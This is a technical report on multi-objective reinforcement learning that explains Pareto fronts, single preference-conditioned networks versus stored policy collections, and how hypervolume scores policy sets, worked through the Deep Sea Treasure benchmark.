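# One policy network for the whole Pareto front: how it is trained and how hypervolume scores it

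## Conflicting rewards and the Pareto front

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent on several separate rewards at once. In an example from Kanazawa and Gupta's *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a walking robot should move fast and also use little electricity. When the rewards conflict, no single way of acting is best on all of them. The best compromises form the Pareto front, and someone has to choose among them. Many methods train and store a separate neural network for each compromise, while others train one network that can produce any of them on request. Researchers usually compare the results by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of compromises dominates.

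### Reinforcement learning with one reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, such as its position on a map, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions or into probabilities over actions; in most current work it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 1 they all count equally). The value function gives the expected return from each state onwards under a given policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and policy-gradient methods do so by running the policy, recording the run and then changing the parameters:

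θ ← θ + η Σₜ Gₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, Gₜ is the return from that step on, and η sets the size of the change. Actions that led to high returns become more probable. Returns vary a lot from run to run, which makes this update noisy. Most later versions therefore replace Gₜ with the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

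The underlying formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

### Several rewards at once

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from a standard one only in its reward function, which returns a vector with one entry for each of m objectives, where m is at least two. Each policy π therefore has a return vector G(π) = (G₁(π), …, Gₘ(π)), whose entries are the expected discounted sums of the separate rewards.

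Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward, which can rank any two policies and so gives "the best policy" a meaning. When the reward is a vector, two policies may have no order, because each can do better on a different objective.

Some researchers consider the reward vector unnecessary because a designer can train on a weighted sum of the rewards instead. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) accept this for cases where the user's preferences are fully known and unlikely to change. In other cases, they argue, the designer guesses the coefficients, trains, looks at the behaviour and guesses again. Good coefficients are hard to guess because behaviour need not change in proportion to them. For example, doubling the reward for power may not double a plant's output. Guessing also leaves engineers to make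 decisions that belong to other people. In one of the guide's examples, a fuller reservoir means more water for farmers downstream but a higher risk of floods for people on the shore, and an engineer's choice of coefficients would implicitly decide how much flood risk to accept in exchange for more water.

Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a device whose piston has to engage both quickly and smoothly, as evidence that the guessing can lead to worse policies. The earlier study trained on a single blended reward and got acceptable behaviour. The later one tried several ways of combining the two goals and found better policies. The example covers only one machine, but it is instructive because the designers could not have learned from the earlier result that better compromises were available.

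### Dominance, front and set

Some comparisons between vectors need no opinion about which objective matters more. One return vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

G(π) dominates G(π′) when Gᵢ(π) ≥ Gᵢ(π′) for every i, and Gᵢ(π) > Gᵢ(π′) for some i.

Nobody who wants more of each objective has a reason to prefer a dominated policy. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal. The Pareto set contains all such policies, and the Pareto front contains their return vectors. The set is usually larger than the front because policies that behave differently can earn identical returns and so share a point on the front.

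Hayes and colleagues apply "Pareto front" to the policies, while Kanazawa and Gupta distinguish the front from the policies, as this report does. The front has more than one point only when the objectives conflict. If one policy is best on every objective, its return vector dominates or equals all the others, and the front is a single point.

### Deep Sea Treasure

The standard small example is Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and colleagues introduced in 2011 in a set of test problems. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid ten cells wide and eleven deep. It can move up, down, left or right, and each move takes 1 unit of time. Ten treasures lie along the sea floor, with the more valuable ones farther from the start. The run ends when the submarine reaches any treasure, or after 1,000 steps if it reaches none. The environment is deterministic.

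For each treasure, the shortest route gives the best return. With treasure first, time second and no discounting, the ten best return vectors are these:

| Return vector (treasure, time) | Extra treasure over the row above | Extra steps over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | – | – |
| (2, −3) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, −5) | 1 | 2 |
| (5, −7) | 2 | 2 |
| (8, −8) | 3 | 1 |
| (16, −9) | 8 | 1 |
| (24, −13) | 8 | 4 |
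| (50, −14) | 26 | 1 |
| (74, −17) | 24 | 3 |
| (124, −19) | 50 | 2 |

None of the ten points dominates another. Every entry in the last two columns is positive, so each row has more treasure but takes more steps than every row above it. For example, (50, −14) has 26 more units of treasure than (24, −13) but takes one more step.

Every other outcome is worse than some point in the table. If the submarine bumps into the edge of the grid, it stays where it is and still gets the −1 for the step. A run that collects the treasure worth 8 after one such bump ends at (8, −9), which both (8, −8) and (16, −9) dominate. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* that removing a collision from a run always improves it, and that some run that finds a treasure always dominates a run that times out. Detours also waste steps, so the front consists of exactly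 ten points, as Wiering, Withagen and Drugan (2014) also state in *Model-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

The ten points are the front only for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin at the start and heads for either the nearest treasure or the farthest. Its average return is (62.5, −10), which dominates both (24, −13) and (50, −14). Whether the average is the right measure depends on the use. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, consider a choice between a treatment with strong effects and severe side effects and another that is weak and mild. Alternating between them could look good on average across many patients but be unacceptable for each one. Kanazawa and Gupta add that people who deploy trained agents often prefer deterministic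 policies, because random ones are unpredictable and their quality is harder to assure. They use randomness to explore during training and switch it off for evaluation. Most published results on this problem refer to the ten-point front.

Published results do not all use the same treasure values, however. MO-Gymnasium's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page documents a widely available software version, whose default map dates from 2019 and has a largest treasure worth 23.7. That map has a convex front, meaning it bulges outward, towards better returns. The original values are also available as "concave", because their front sags inward. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports results on a ten-point concave front, whereas *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) describes the front of its version as strictly convex. The shape strongly affects some methods, so scores from the two maps are not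 comparable. All Deep Sea Treasure numbers here use the original values.

This problem is very easy for learning algorithms. The submarine can reach only about sixty cells, so an agent can store all it needs to know for a single trade-off in a table of about 240 numbers, one for each move in each cell. The problem has stayed popular anyway. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2022) found it in eight of the fourteen publications they tabulated in *A Survey on Discrete Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, more than any other problem. It is useful because its front is known, so anyone can count how many of the best compromises a method finds. On a simulated robot, nobody can list the best compromises, and a method that misses half of them may look perfectly good.

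### Scalarisation and preference weights

To choose among the ten points, a user has to bring in some preference. Scalarisation is any rule that turns a return vector into a single number, and once there is such a rule every pair of policies has an order again. The commonest rule is linear. The user supplies preference weights w₁, …, wₘ, which are non-negative and sum to one, and the score of a policy is the weighted sum

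w₁G₁(π) + w₂G₂(π) + … + wₘGₘ(π).

With weights of 0.5 on treasure and 0.5 on time, the farthest treasure scores 0.5 × 124 − 0.5 × 19 = 52.5 and the nearest scores 0, so the submarine should go to the farthest one. With weights of 0.05 on treasure and 0.95 on time, the farthest scores −11.85 and the nearest scores −0.9, so the submarine should take the nearest one, directly beneath it.

An objective's influence on a weighted sum depends on the units of its reward as well as its weight. In the example, treasure runs up to 124 and time only to 19, so treasure still determines the result when the two have equal weights. A user who wants a balanced result may therefore have to set very unequal weights. A more serious limit is that on some fronts, no choice of weights selects certain points. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried ten evenly spaced weightings on Deep Sea Treasure and ended with only the nearest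 and the farthest treasure.

If the weights are known in advance and will stay fixed, one training run on the weighted sum is enough. Learning the whole front is useful when the weights are unknown or could change. Prices may move, several parties may have to agree, or the user may be unable to state a preference before seeing the options. In another of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a wind-farm operator wants more power and less wear on the turbines, but no one can fix the exchange rate between the two beforehand because too little is known about how the turbines' operation affects later repair costs.

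### Many stored networks or one

The direct way to cover a Pareto front is to train and keep a separate policy for each of many trade-offs. This is manageable for Deep Sea Treasure, which needs only ten policies, but harder for continuous problems and for problems with more objectives. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* that the Pareto set of a problem with m objectives generally has m − 1 dimensions, which makes it a curve for two objectives and a surface for three. The number of policies needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If thirty policies cover a curve closely enough, the same spacing in each direction takes about 900 policies on a surface and 27,000 with a fourth objective.

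Real figures are of that order. Shu and colleagues cite a three-objective robot task on which an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of policies in parallel, stored more than 1,000 neural network policies. The algorithm put no limit on its archive, so a user might manage with fewer. But a finite collection also has gaps, and storing fewer policies widens them. A user whose preference falls into a gap gets the nearest stored policy, which may not match it well.

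The alternative is one network that takes both the state and the desired trade-off as input. Changing the trade-off changes the behaviour without further training, and because this input can vary continuously, the network can also cover trade-offs that fall between those of separately stored policies. A related design uses a hypernetwork, a network that takes the user's preference as input and outputs all the parameters of a policy network. In both designs, memory use no longer grows with the number of trade-offs offered.

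One network may not be able to hold so many behaviours, since fast running and economical walking may call for quite different control. The developers of the evolutionary algorithm argued that no single continuous family of policies represents the Pareto set efficiently. Shu and colleagues report the opposite for robot control, that a curved line or surface in the space of policy parameters approximates the set well. Their hypernetwork can only produce smooth families of this kind, so the shape alone is weak evidence. Better evidence is that its policies performed better overall on seven robot problems than those of two other methods, including the evolutionary algorithm.

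The extra input can be a set of preference weights, a target return for the policy to aim for (as in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*), or a latent code (as in Kanazawa and Gupta's method). A latent code is a random vector with no preset meaning that selects one of the network's behaviours.

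## How hypervolume scores a set of policies

Running a single network on many preferences, target returns or latent codes gives a set of return vectors, as does running every policy in a stored collection. Li and Yao note in *Dominance Move* (2017) that the sets optimisers produce usually do not dominate one another, because each is better in some places. Hypervolume gives every set a single number, so two sets can be compared even when neither dominates.

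### Definition

Let S be a finite set of return vectors for m objectives, and let r be the reference point, a return vector worse than all the solutions. Each vector G in S defines a box with one corner at r and the opposite corner at G. Hypervolume is the size of all the boxes taken together:

HV(S; r) = λ( ⋃ [r, G] over all G in S ), where [r, G] = {g : rᵢ ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ for every i}

λ is the Lebesgue measure, which is area for two objectives, volume for three, and the corresponding quantity for more. Where boxes overlap, the shared part counts once. A dominated vector adds nothing because its box lies inside another one. A vector that is worse than r on any objective also adds nothing because it has no box.

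This version is for rewards, where more is better. Much of the optimisation literature minimises its objectives instead, so its boxes extend upwards to the reference point. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) define hypervolume that way in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, a survey of its properties and algorithms.

### The calculation for Deep Sea Treasure

With two objectives the boxes form a staircase, and its area is easy to compute by cutting it into vertical strips. For the original treasure values, Kanazawa and Gupta use the reference point (0, −200), which stands for no treasure and 200 steps. Between 74 and 124 units of treasure, only the box of the farthest treasure extends that far. Its route takes 19 steps, so this strip is 50 wide and 200 − 19 = 181 high. Between 50 and 74, the boxes of the two farthest treasures overlap, and the quicker route sets the height at 183. In general,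 if treasure i is worth Tᵢ and takes nᵢ steps, and T₀ = 0,

HV = Σᵢ (Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁)(200 − nᵢ)

| Treasure | Steps | Strip width | Strip height | Strip area | Loss if only this point is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 199 | 199 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 197 | 197 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 195 | 195 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 193 | 386 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 192 | 576 | 3 |
| 16 | 9 | 8 | 191 | 1,528 | 32 |
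| 24 | 13 | 8 | 187 | 1,496 | 8 |
| 50 | 14 | 26 | 186 | 4,836 | 78 |
| 74 | 17 | 24 | 183 | 4,392 | 48 |
| 124 | 19 | 50 | 181 | 9,050 | 9,050 |

The areas add up to 22,855, which matches the published score of the true front. The values in the last column are much smaller than the areas because, when a point is missing, the next treasure's box still covers most of its strip. The exception is the farthest treasure, whose strip no other box covers.

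The farthest treasure alone scores 124 × 181 = 22,444, or 98.2% of the optimum. Adding the nearest one brings the total to 22,462, or 98.3%. The other eight treasures together add the remaining 393 units. An agent that has learned to reach only the nearest and farthest treasures therefore scores within 2% of the optimum.

This happened in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, where one baseline found only the two ends of the front and averaged 22,437 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 49. Four runs at 22,462 and one that wasted a single step on the way to the farthest treasure would give those figures. Methods that rely on weighted sums are prone to this result because only two policies on the original map are best for some weighting, as *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out.

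With the reference point at (0, −25), the optimum falls to 1,155 and the farthest treasure alone scores 124 × 6 = 744, or 64% of the optimum. The shortfall is 411 units in both cases. Moving the reference point down by one step adds 124 units to any set that includes the farthest treasure, so the differences between such sets stay fixed while the totals grow. At (0, −1000), the worst return the original time limit allows, the farthest treasure alone would score 99.7% of the optimum. On this problem, the shortfall in units is therefore more informative than the percentage reached.

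### Strict monotonicity

Suppose that for every vector in set B, set A contains one that equals or dominates it, but the reverse is not true. A is then at least as good as B for every user and better for some. Hypervolume always gives A the higher score, a property called strict monotonicity.

Every box of B lies inside some box of A, so A's hypervolume is at least as large as B's. A also contains at least one vector G that no vector in B equals or dominates. None of B's boxes reaches a small region just inside the outer corner of G's box, so A's hypervolume is larger. This argument assumes that G is better than the reference point on every objective, since otherwise its box has no volume.

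Simpler scores lack this property. If a set is scored by the number of undominated policies in it, and training finds one policy that dominates three old ones, the score falls by two although the set has improved. Scores for how evenly the points are spaced have the same defect. Guerreiro and colleagues wrote in 2020 that strict monotonicity was still unique to indicators based on hypervolume, and they credited hypervolume's wide acceptance to such properties.

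The true front therefore has the highest possible score. Since any real improvement to a set raises its score, a researcher can compare two methods on a simulated robot without knowing the front. When the highest possible score is known, a set that reaches it must be complete. On Deep Sea Treasure, only a set with all ten treasures scores 22,855. Kanazawa and Gupta report a mean of 22,855.0 with zero spread, so their method found the whole front in every run.

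However, a higher score does not show that a set is better for every user. When each set has something the other lacks, the ranking depends on the researcher's choices.

### How the reference point can reverse a ranking

Moving the reference point by one step can reverse which of two sets of policies has the higher hypervolume. Suppose one set contains a single policy that fetches the farthest treasure, and the other contains nine policies that fetch all the others. At the reference point (0, −27), the nine policies score higher, 1,003 to 992. At (0, −28), the single policy scores higher, 1,116 to 1,077, and at (0, −200) its lead grows to 22,444 to 13,805.

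Li and Yao give an example with two sets, P and Q, and two costs to minimise. With the reference point at (11, 9), P scores 44 and Q scores 40. With the reference point at (10, 11), P scores 48 and Q scores 49. Ishibuchi (2022) found that the choice of reference point also changes the results when comparing real algorithms, and concluded that researchers should use several indicators.

With two objectives, the reference point affects the scores only through the ends of the front. An inner point contributes a rectangle between its two neighbours, so the losses for the inner treasures in the table above are the same for any reference point beyond the front. The boxes of the two end points extend to the reference point, so the ends count for more when it is farther away.

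With more objectives, the score can be even more sensitive to extreme points. In *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning*, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) warn that adding or removing one point near an extreme can change the score wildly. Deep Sea Treasure already has a mild form of this problem. With the reference point at (0, −200), losing the farthest treasure lowers the score by 40%, while losing the next one lowers it by 0.2%.

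### Rescaling and normalisation

Two sources seem to disagree about whether the units of the objectives matter, but both are correct because they concern different operations. Guerreiro and colleagues state that rescaling the objectives does not change the order of the sets. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists normalisation among the choices that can have a large effect.

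If each move took a minute and a researcher counted time in seconds, every strip would become 60 times as high. The front's score would rise to 1,371,300, and every other set's score would grow by the same factor. The ranking would stay the same as long as the researcher also converted the reference point.

Normalisation often moves the reference point as well. A common method maps the worst and best values of each objective to 0 and 1 and measures hypervolume from the origin. On Deep Sea Treasure this puts the reference point at (1, −19), so the boxes for both end points of the front have zero area. The farthest treasure alone therefore scores zero, although it scores 98% of the optimal hypervolume when the reference point is (0, −200).

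A non-linear change of scale can reverse a ranking even when the reference point stays at the same return. With the reference point at (1, −28), the policy that reaches the farthest treasure has a hypervolume of 1,107, while the set of nine policies that reach the other treasures has 1,050. If the researcher first takes the natural logarithm of the treasure values, on the view that doubling a small treasure matters as much as doubling a large one, the single policy scores 43 and the set of nine scores 81.

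Some normalisation is hard to avoid with many objectives. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* reports normalised values because its tests include a grid world with up to nine objectives, where raw hypervolumes are around a billion. Even normalised scores are difficult to compare between problems with different numbers of objectives. A box that covers 90% of the range on every objective fills 81% of the space with two objectives but only 39% with nine.

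### Bias towards some parts of the front

Any score that ranks all sets must favour some arrangements of points over others. De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe hypervolume as biased towards the central regions of objective space, where moving outwards adds the most volume. On a front with corners and gaps, hypervolume favours the points that stick out furthest from their neighbours.

Suppose a user of the submarine can store only a few policies and repeatedly picks the one that adds most to the hypervolume from (0, −200). The first choice is the farthest treasure. The second is the treasure worth 50, which raises the score to 22,694, and the third is the one worth 16, which raises it to 22,774, or 99.6% of the optimum. All three routes take at least nine steps, so a user limited to seven steps can't use any of them. Yet removing any one of the four treasures within that limit from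 the full set would lower the score by only 2 units.

Picking policies greedily in this way, one at a time, always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best hypervolume possible with that number of policies. This is because hypervolume is submodular, meaning that a point never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. The guarantee does not cover how well the chosen policies suit a particular user.

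The spacing of points that maximizes hypervolume is known only in simple cases. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, when the front is a continuous straight line, the best set of a given size is evenly spaced between two outer points, whose position depends partly on the reference point. For two-objective fronts of other shapes, researchers know only how the density of points behaves as their number approaches infinity, and they know little about fronts with three objectives. *Reference Point Specification in Greedy Inclusion Hypervolume-based Subset Selection*, a study of two-objective problems, reports that with some reference points, an uneven set has a higher hypervolume than a more uniform one.

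### The cost of exact computation

Computing hypervolume for two objectives is fast because it only requires sorting the points and adding up the strips. For three objectives, an algorithm sorts the points by the third objective and cuts the volume into horizontal slabs. Each slab's volume is its thickness times the two-objective hypervolume of its base, and the total is the sum of these volumes. Four objectives require a three-objective calculation for every slab, and so on. Each extra objective typically multiplies the running time of such algorithms by up to the number of points.

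Another exact method adds the areas of all the boxes, subtracts the overlaps of every pair, adds back the overlaps of every triple, and so on. For the ten treasures, this takes 1,023 terms instead of ten strips, and each additional point roughly doubles the number of terms.

No known algorithm avoids this growth in general. Computing hypervolume for an arbitrary number of objectives is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Efficient exact algorithms exist for small, fixed numbers of objectives. For more objectives, researchers can estimate the score by drawing random points and counting how many fall inside a box. Li and Yao consider this method a good balance between accuracy and running time.

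The time needed to compute hypervolume affects how researchers monitor training. When Kanazawa and Gupta tested their single network on a decision tree with six objectives, they sampled only 300 or 400 latent codes at each training step to keep the calculation manageable. They sampled 1,500 for the final score, which took about half an hour. The final scores were higher than those in the training curves because the larger sample contained more good policies.

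### Choosing a reference point in practice

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* describes the reference point as a lower bound on the returns an agent can achieve. With such a point every policy counts toward the score, but the point can be so far away that the ends of the front largely determine the result. The more common choice is a point slightly worse than the nadir, which is the vector of each objective's worst value on the front. For Deep Sea Treasure the nadir is (1, −19). Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2017) noted that nobody had examined in detail whether this choice makes comparisons fair, possibly because it seemed to work well.

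Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, use a rule that puts the reference point one tenth of the range beyond the worst values. For rewards it is

rᵢ = minᵢ − (maxᵢ − minᵢ)/10

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values of objective i among the undominated points. For costs it is rᵢ = maxᵢ + (maxᵢ − minᵢ)/10. On Deep Sea Treasure, treasure ranges over 123 units and time over 18, so the rule gives (−11.3, −20.8). No run can end with negative treasure, but the reference point does not have to be achievable.

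| Reference point | All ten points | Farthest treasure alone | Nearest and farthest together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −200) | 22,855 | 22,444 (98.2%) | 22,462 (98.3%) |
| (0, −25) | 1,155 | 744 (64.4%) | 762 (66.0%) |
| One-tenth rule, (−11.3, −20.8) | 857.9 | 243.5 (28.4%) | 464.9 (54.2%) |
| Nadir, (1, −19) | 393 | 0 | 0 |

Under the one-tenth rule, the nearest treasure alone scores 243.5, the same as the farthest treasure alone. A set with only these two ends scores little more than half of the optimum, which is a much clearer sign that eight compromises are missing.

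A related rule of thumb is to multiply the nadir by 1.1. This works for positive costs but fails for positive rewards, because multiplying them makes the value better. On Deep Sea Treasure, it would give (1.1, −20.9) and exclude the nearest treasure.

When the true front is unknown, researchers usually take the nadir from the undominated points in the pooled results of all the compared algorithms. Tang and colleagues found that this fails when the algorithms differ widely in quality. All of a weaker algorithm's points can fall outside the reference region, so the weaker algorithms score zero and can't be told apart. They therefore applied the one-tenth rule to undominated solutions from random sampling instead. This gives weak algorithms nonzero scores, but it puts the reference point further from the front, which gives the extremes more influence.

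### What makes two published scores comparable

A hypervolume figure means little without its settings. Wizwand's online leaderboard *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning on Deep Sea Treasure* lists one method twice in the same column, with scores of 22,845.4 and 8.71. It also lists an entry called "Optimal" with a score of 9.92. The entries evidently use different scales, so ranking them by score is meaningless.

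A paper has to state the reference point, any normalisation and its limits, the exact version of the problem, and the discount factor, which changes the return vectors. On the convex map, Kanazawa and Gupta use a discount factor of 0.99 and the reference point (0, −19), and the true front has a hypervolume of 241.73. Without discounting, the same ten routes would have a hypervolume of 259.6, and the farthest treasure would add nothing because its 19 steps would give a time return of −19, the same as the reference point's.

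The number of policies matters when comparing a single network with a stored collection. Adding a policy to a set can never lower its hypervolume, and a network with a continuous input can supply as many policies as the researcher wants. A network sampled 1,500 times therefore has an advantage over an archive of thirty policies that comes partly from the number of samples. That advantage is fair if the question is how useful the set is to someone who can search through it, but it is weak evidence of the average policy's quality.

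In environments with random outcomes, a paper also needs to state how many test runs produced each return vector. Hypervolume discards dominated vectors, so if each vector comes from one run, the calculation tends to keep the lucky runs and overstate the score. On a control problem with random disturbances, Kanazawa and Gupta ran each of 1,500 policies for 200 test episodes, which removes most of this effect.

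## Which trade-offs preference weights can reach

A network that takes preference weights as input needs a rule for turning them into a target. The usual rule is the weighted sum, which can reach only two of the ten points on the Deep Sea Treasure front. How much this matters depends on whether the agent may act at random.

### Supported points and coverage sets

Let w be the weight on treasure and 1 − w the weight on time. A treasure worth T that takes n steps scores wT − (1 − w)n. The nearest and farthest treasures tie when 123w = 18(1 − w), which gives w = 18/141, or about 0.128. The farthest treasure wins above that weight and the nearest wins below it.

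No weight makes any of the other eight treasures the best choice. Where the nearest and farthest treasures tie, both score −0.74, and the best of the rest, the treasure worth 2, scores −2.36. Raising w from there favors the farthest treasure most, and lowering it favors the nearest. On a graph of the front, the other eight points lie below the straight line between those two ends. On that line, 50 units of treasure would take about 8 steps, but the real route takes 14.

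A point on the front is supported if it is best for some weighted sum of the objectives, so this front has two supported points. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two sets of policies that a learner can aim for. A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every choice of preference weights. A Pareto coverage set contains a policy for every point on the front, so it serves any user who prefers more of each objective, even if no weighted sum can express that user's preferences. If the submarine's policies are deterministic, the smallest convex coverage set has two policies and the smallest Pareto coverage set has ten. On a strictly convex front, every point is supported, so a convex coverage set also covers the whole front.

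### What randomised policies add

The earlier coin toss between the two end treasures need not be fair. If the submarine heads for the farthest one with probability p, its average return is (1 + 123p, −1 − 18p), which lies on the line between the two ends. Three such policies are enough to dominate all eight middle treasures on average:

| Chance of the farthest treasure | Average return | Treasures it dominates |
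|---|---|---|
| 10% | (13.3, −2.8) | 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| 20% | (25.6, −4.6) | 3, 5, 8, 16, 24 |
| 60% | (74.8, −11.8) | 24, 50, 74 |

A stationary policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, can produce any of these averages. The nearest treasure is directly below the start, and a shortest route to the farthest one begins by moving right, so the policy can randomise between "down" and "right" in the starting cell and be deterministic everywhere else.

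The same holds for every problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the return vectors of stationary randomised policies form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. They note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregularly shaped. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) add in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and that deterministic policies produce all the corners. Their proof assumes that a run can start in any state.

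The reason lies in the occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The return vector is a weighted total of these shares:

G(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions

The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations that require the time spent in each state to match the flow into it. These solutions form a polytope, and a linear map turns a polytope into another polytope.

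With randomised policies, every point on the front maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. A finite convex coverage set is also enough to build a Pareto coverage set, because mixing its policies gives the remaining points. In the submarine problem, choosing randomly between two stored policies is enough to cover the whole front. Randomising also raises the best possible hypervolume. With the reference point (0, −25), the ten deterministic points score 1,155 and the line between the two ends of the front scores 1,869, so the published optimum is an upper limit only for deterministic policies.

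### Averages and single runs

A mixture can meet a user's requirements on average even if no single run meets them. Suppose a user needs at least 16 units of treasure within 13 steps. The 60% mixture averages 74.8 units in 11.8 steps, but each run brings back either 1 unit, which is too little, or 124 units after 19 steps, which is too late. The treasures worth 16 and 24 meet both limits every time, but no weighted sum selects either of them.

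If u is the function that gives a user's satisfaction with a return vector, the two cases correspond to different quantities:

- scalarised expected returns: u(E[G]), the satisfaction with the average
- expected scalarised returns: E[u(G)], the average satisfaction with single runs

For a weighted sum, the utility of the average return equals the average utility of the returns. For other utility functions, maximising one can favour a different policy from maximising the other. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately. Hayes and colleagues also rule out some randomised policies whatever their average return, such as a dam policy with a small chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir onto a town.

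For users who can't accept randomness, a Pareto coverage set has to fill the gaps in the front with deterministic policies. These may need memory, because deterministic policies that also take past rewards into account can dominate some stationary deterministic ones, according to a 1982 result cited by Hayes and colleagues. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares whole distributions of returns instead of averages, with autonomous driving as a motivating case.

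### Why weights still land on corners

Even a user who cares only about averages will rarely get a mixture from a weighted sum. At w = 18/141, the two end treasures and every mixture of them tie. At any other weight, the best policy is one of the ends. The only weight that allows a mixture therefore doesn't determine which one, and moving from just below that weight to just above it changes the average treasure from 1 to 124.

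Lu and colleagues identify this, together with the tendency of most reinforcement learning algorithms to settle on deterministic policies, as the main reason weighted-sum methods find so few compromises. Almost every weight vector selects a corner of the polytope. Only weights exactly perpendicular to a flat face select the points inside that face, and they select all of them at once. A neural network that learns the best return as a function of the weights has to fit sudden jumps, which makes training unstable.

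If the environment is fully known, one can avoid the weights. Li and colleagues prove that neighbouring corners of the front almost always come from policies that differ in a single state. In the submarine problem, for example, changing the move in the starting cell from "right" to "down" turns a policy for the farthest treasure into one for the nearest. Their algorithm finds one corner by ordinary optimisation, evaluates every policy that differs from it in one state, works out which faces of the front meet at that corner, and moves on to the neighbouring corners. The submarine problem has about sixty cells with three alternative moves in each, so there are about 180 policies to check at each corner. The method returns the exact front, including its faces, but it needs a table of all states, so it cannot be used on a robot with continuous sensors.

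### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Another remedy is to replace the weighted sum. Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarisation measures how far a return vector falls short of a utopia point I, which is at least as good as the best attainable value on every objective. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst shortfall:

minimise maxₖ wₖ(Iₖ − Gₖ)

With the utopia point at (125, 0), one unit better than the best value on each objective, every treasure is best for some range of weights, even with deterministic policies:

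| Treasure | Weight on treasure for which it is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.024–0.039 |
| 3 | 0.039–0.054 |
| 5 | 0.054–0.063 |
| 8 | 0.063–0.071 |
| 16 | 0.071–0.107 |
| 24 | 0.107–0.122 |
| 50 | 0.122–0.185 |
| 74 | 0.185–0.271 |
| 124 | above 0.271 |

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested the idea on this problem in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, using weights in steps of 0.1. Q-learning, which estimates the future return of each action, found two of the ten best policies with weighted sums and eight with the Tchebycheff score. Switching to the Tchebycheff score raised the average hypervolume from 762 to 938, out of a possible 1,155.

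The score alone does not explain this result. With the utopia point above, weights in steps of 0.1 select only the four treasures worth 1, 16, 74 and 124. In the experiment, a single fixed weighting led to six different treasures during training, probably because the agent's estimates and its utopia point kept changing as it learned. The agents almost never found the treasure worth 24, which Van Moffaert and colleagues attribute to the coarse steps. But those steps also skip the weight ranges that select several treasures the agents did find.

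Tchebycheff scores are also awkward to optimise. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. A weighted sum can be split this way, but the maximum in a Tchebycheff score cannot, and Kanazawa and Gupta point out that no Bellman optimality equation exists for this score. Their method uses latent codes instead of either kind of scalarisation.

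Ties are also a problem. With a treasure weight of 0.18, the treasure worth 50 is best, with weighted shortfalls of 13.5 on treasure and 11.5 on time. Only the larger shortfall counts, so a run that wastes two steps on the way gets the same score. Its result, (50, −16), is weakly Pareto-optimal because no other point beats it on both objectives, but (50, −14) dominates it.

### Entropy regularisation in CAPQL

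Lu and colleagues keep the weighted sum and change the rewards. Their algorithm, CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), adds a bonus for randomness to every objective at every step. For preference weights w it maximises the expected discounted sum of

w · r(s, a) + αH(π(s))

where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus turns the flat faces of the front into curved ones. Each weight vector then has exactly one best return vector, which changes continuously with the weights.

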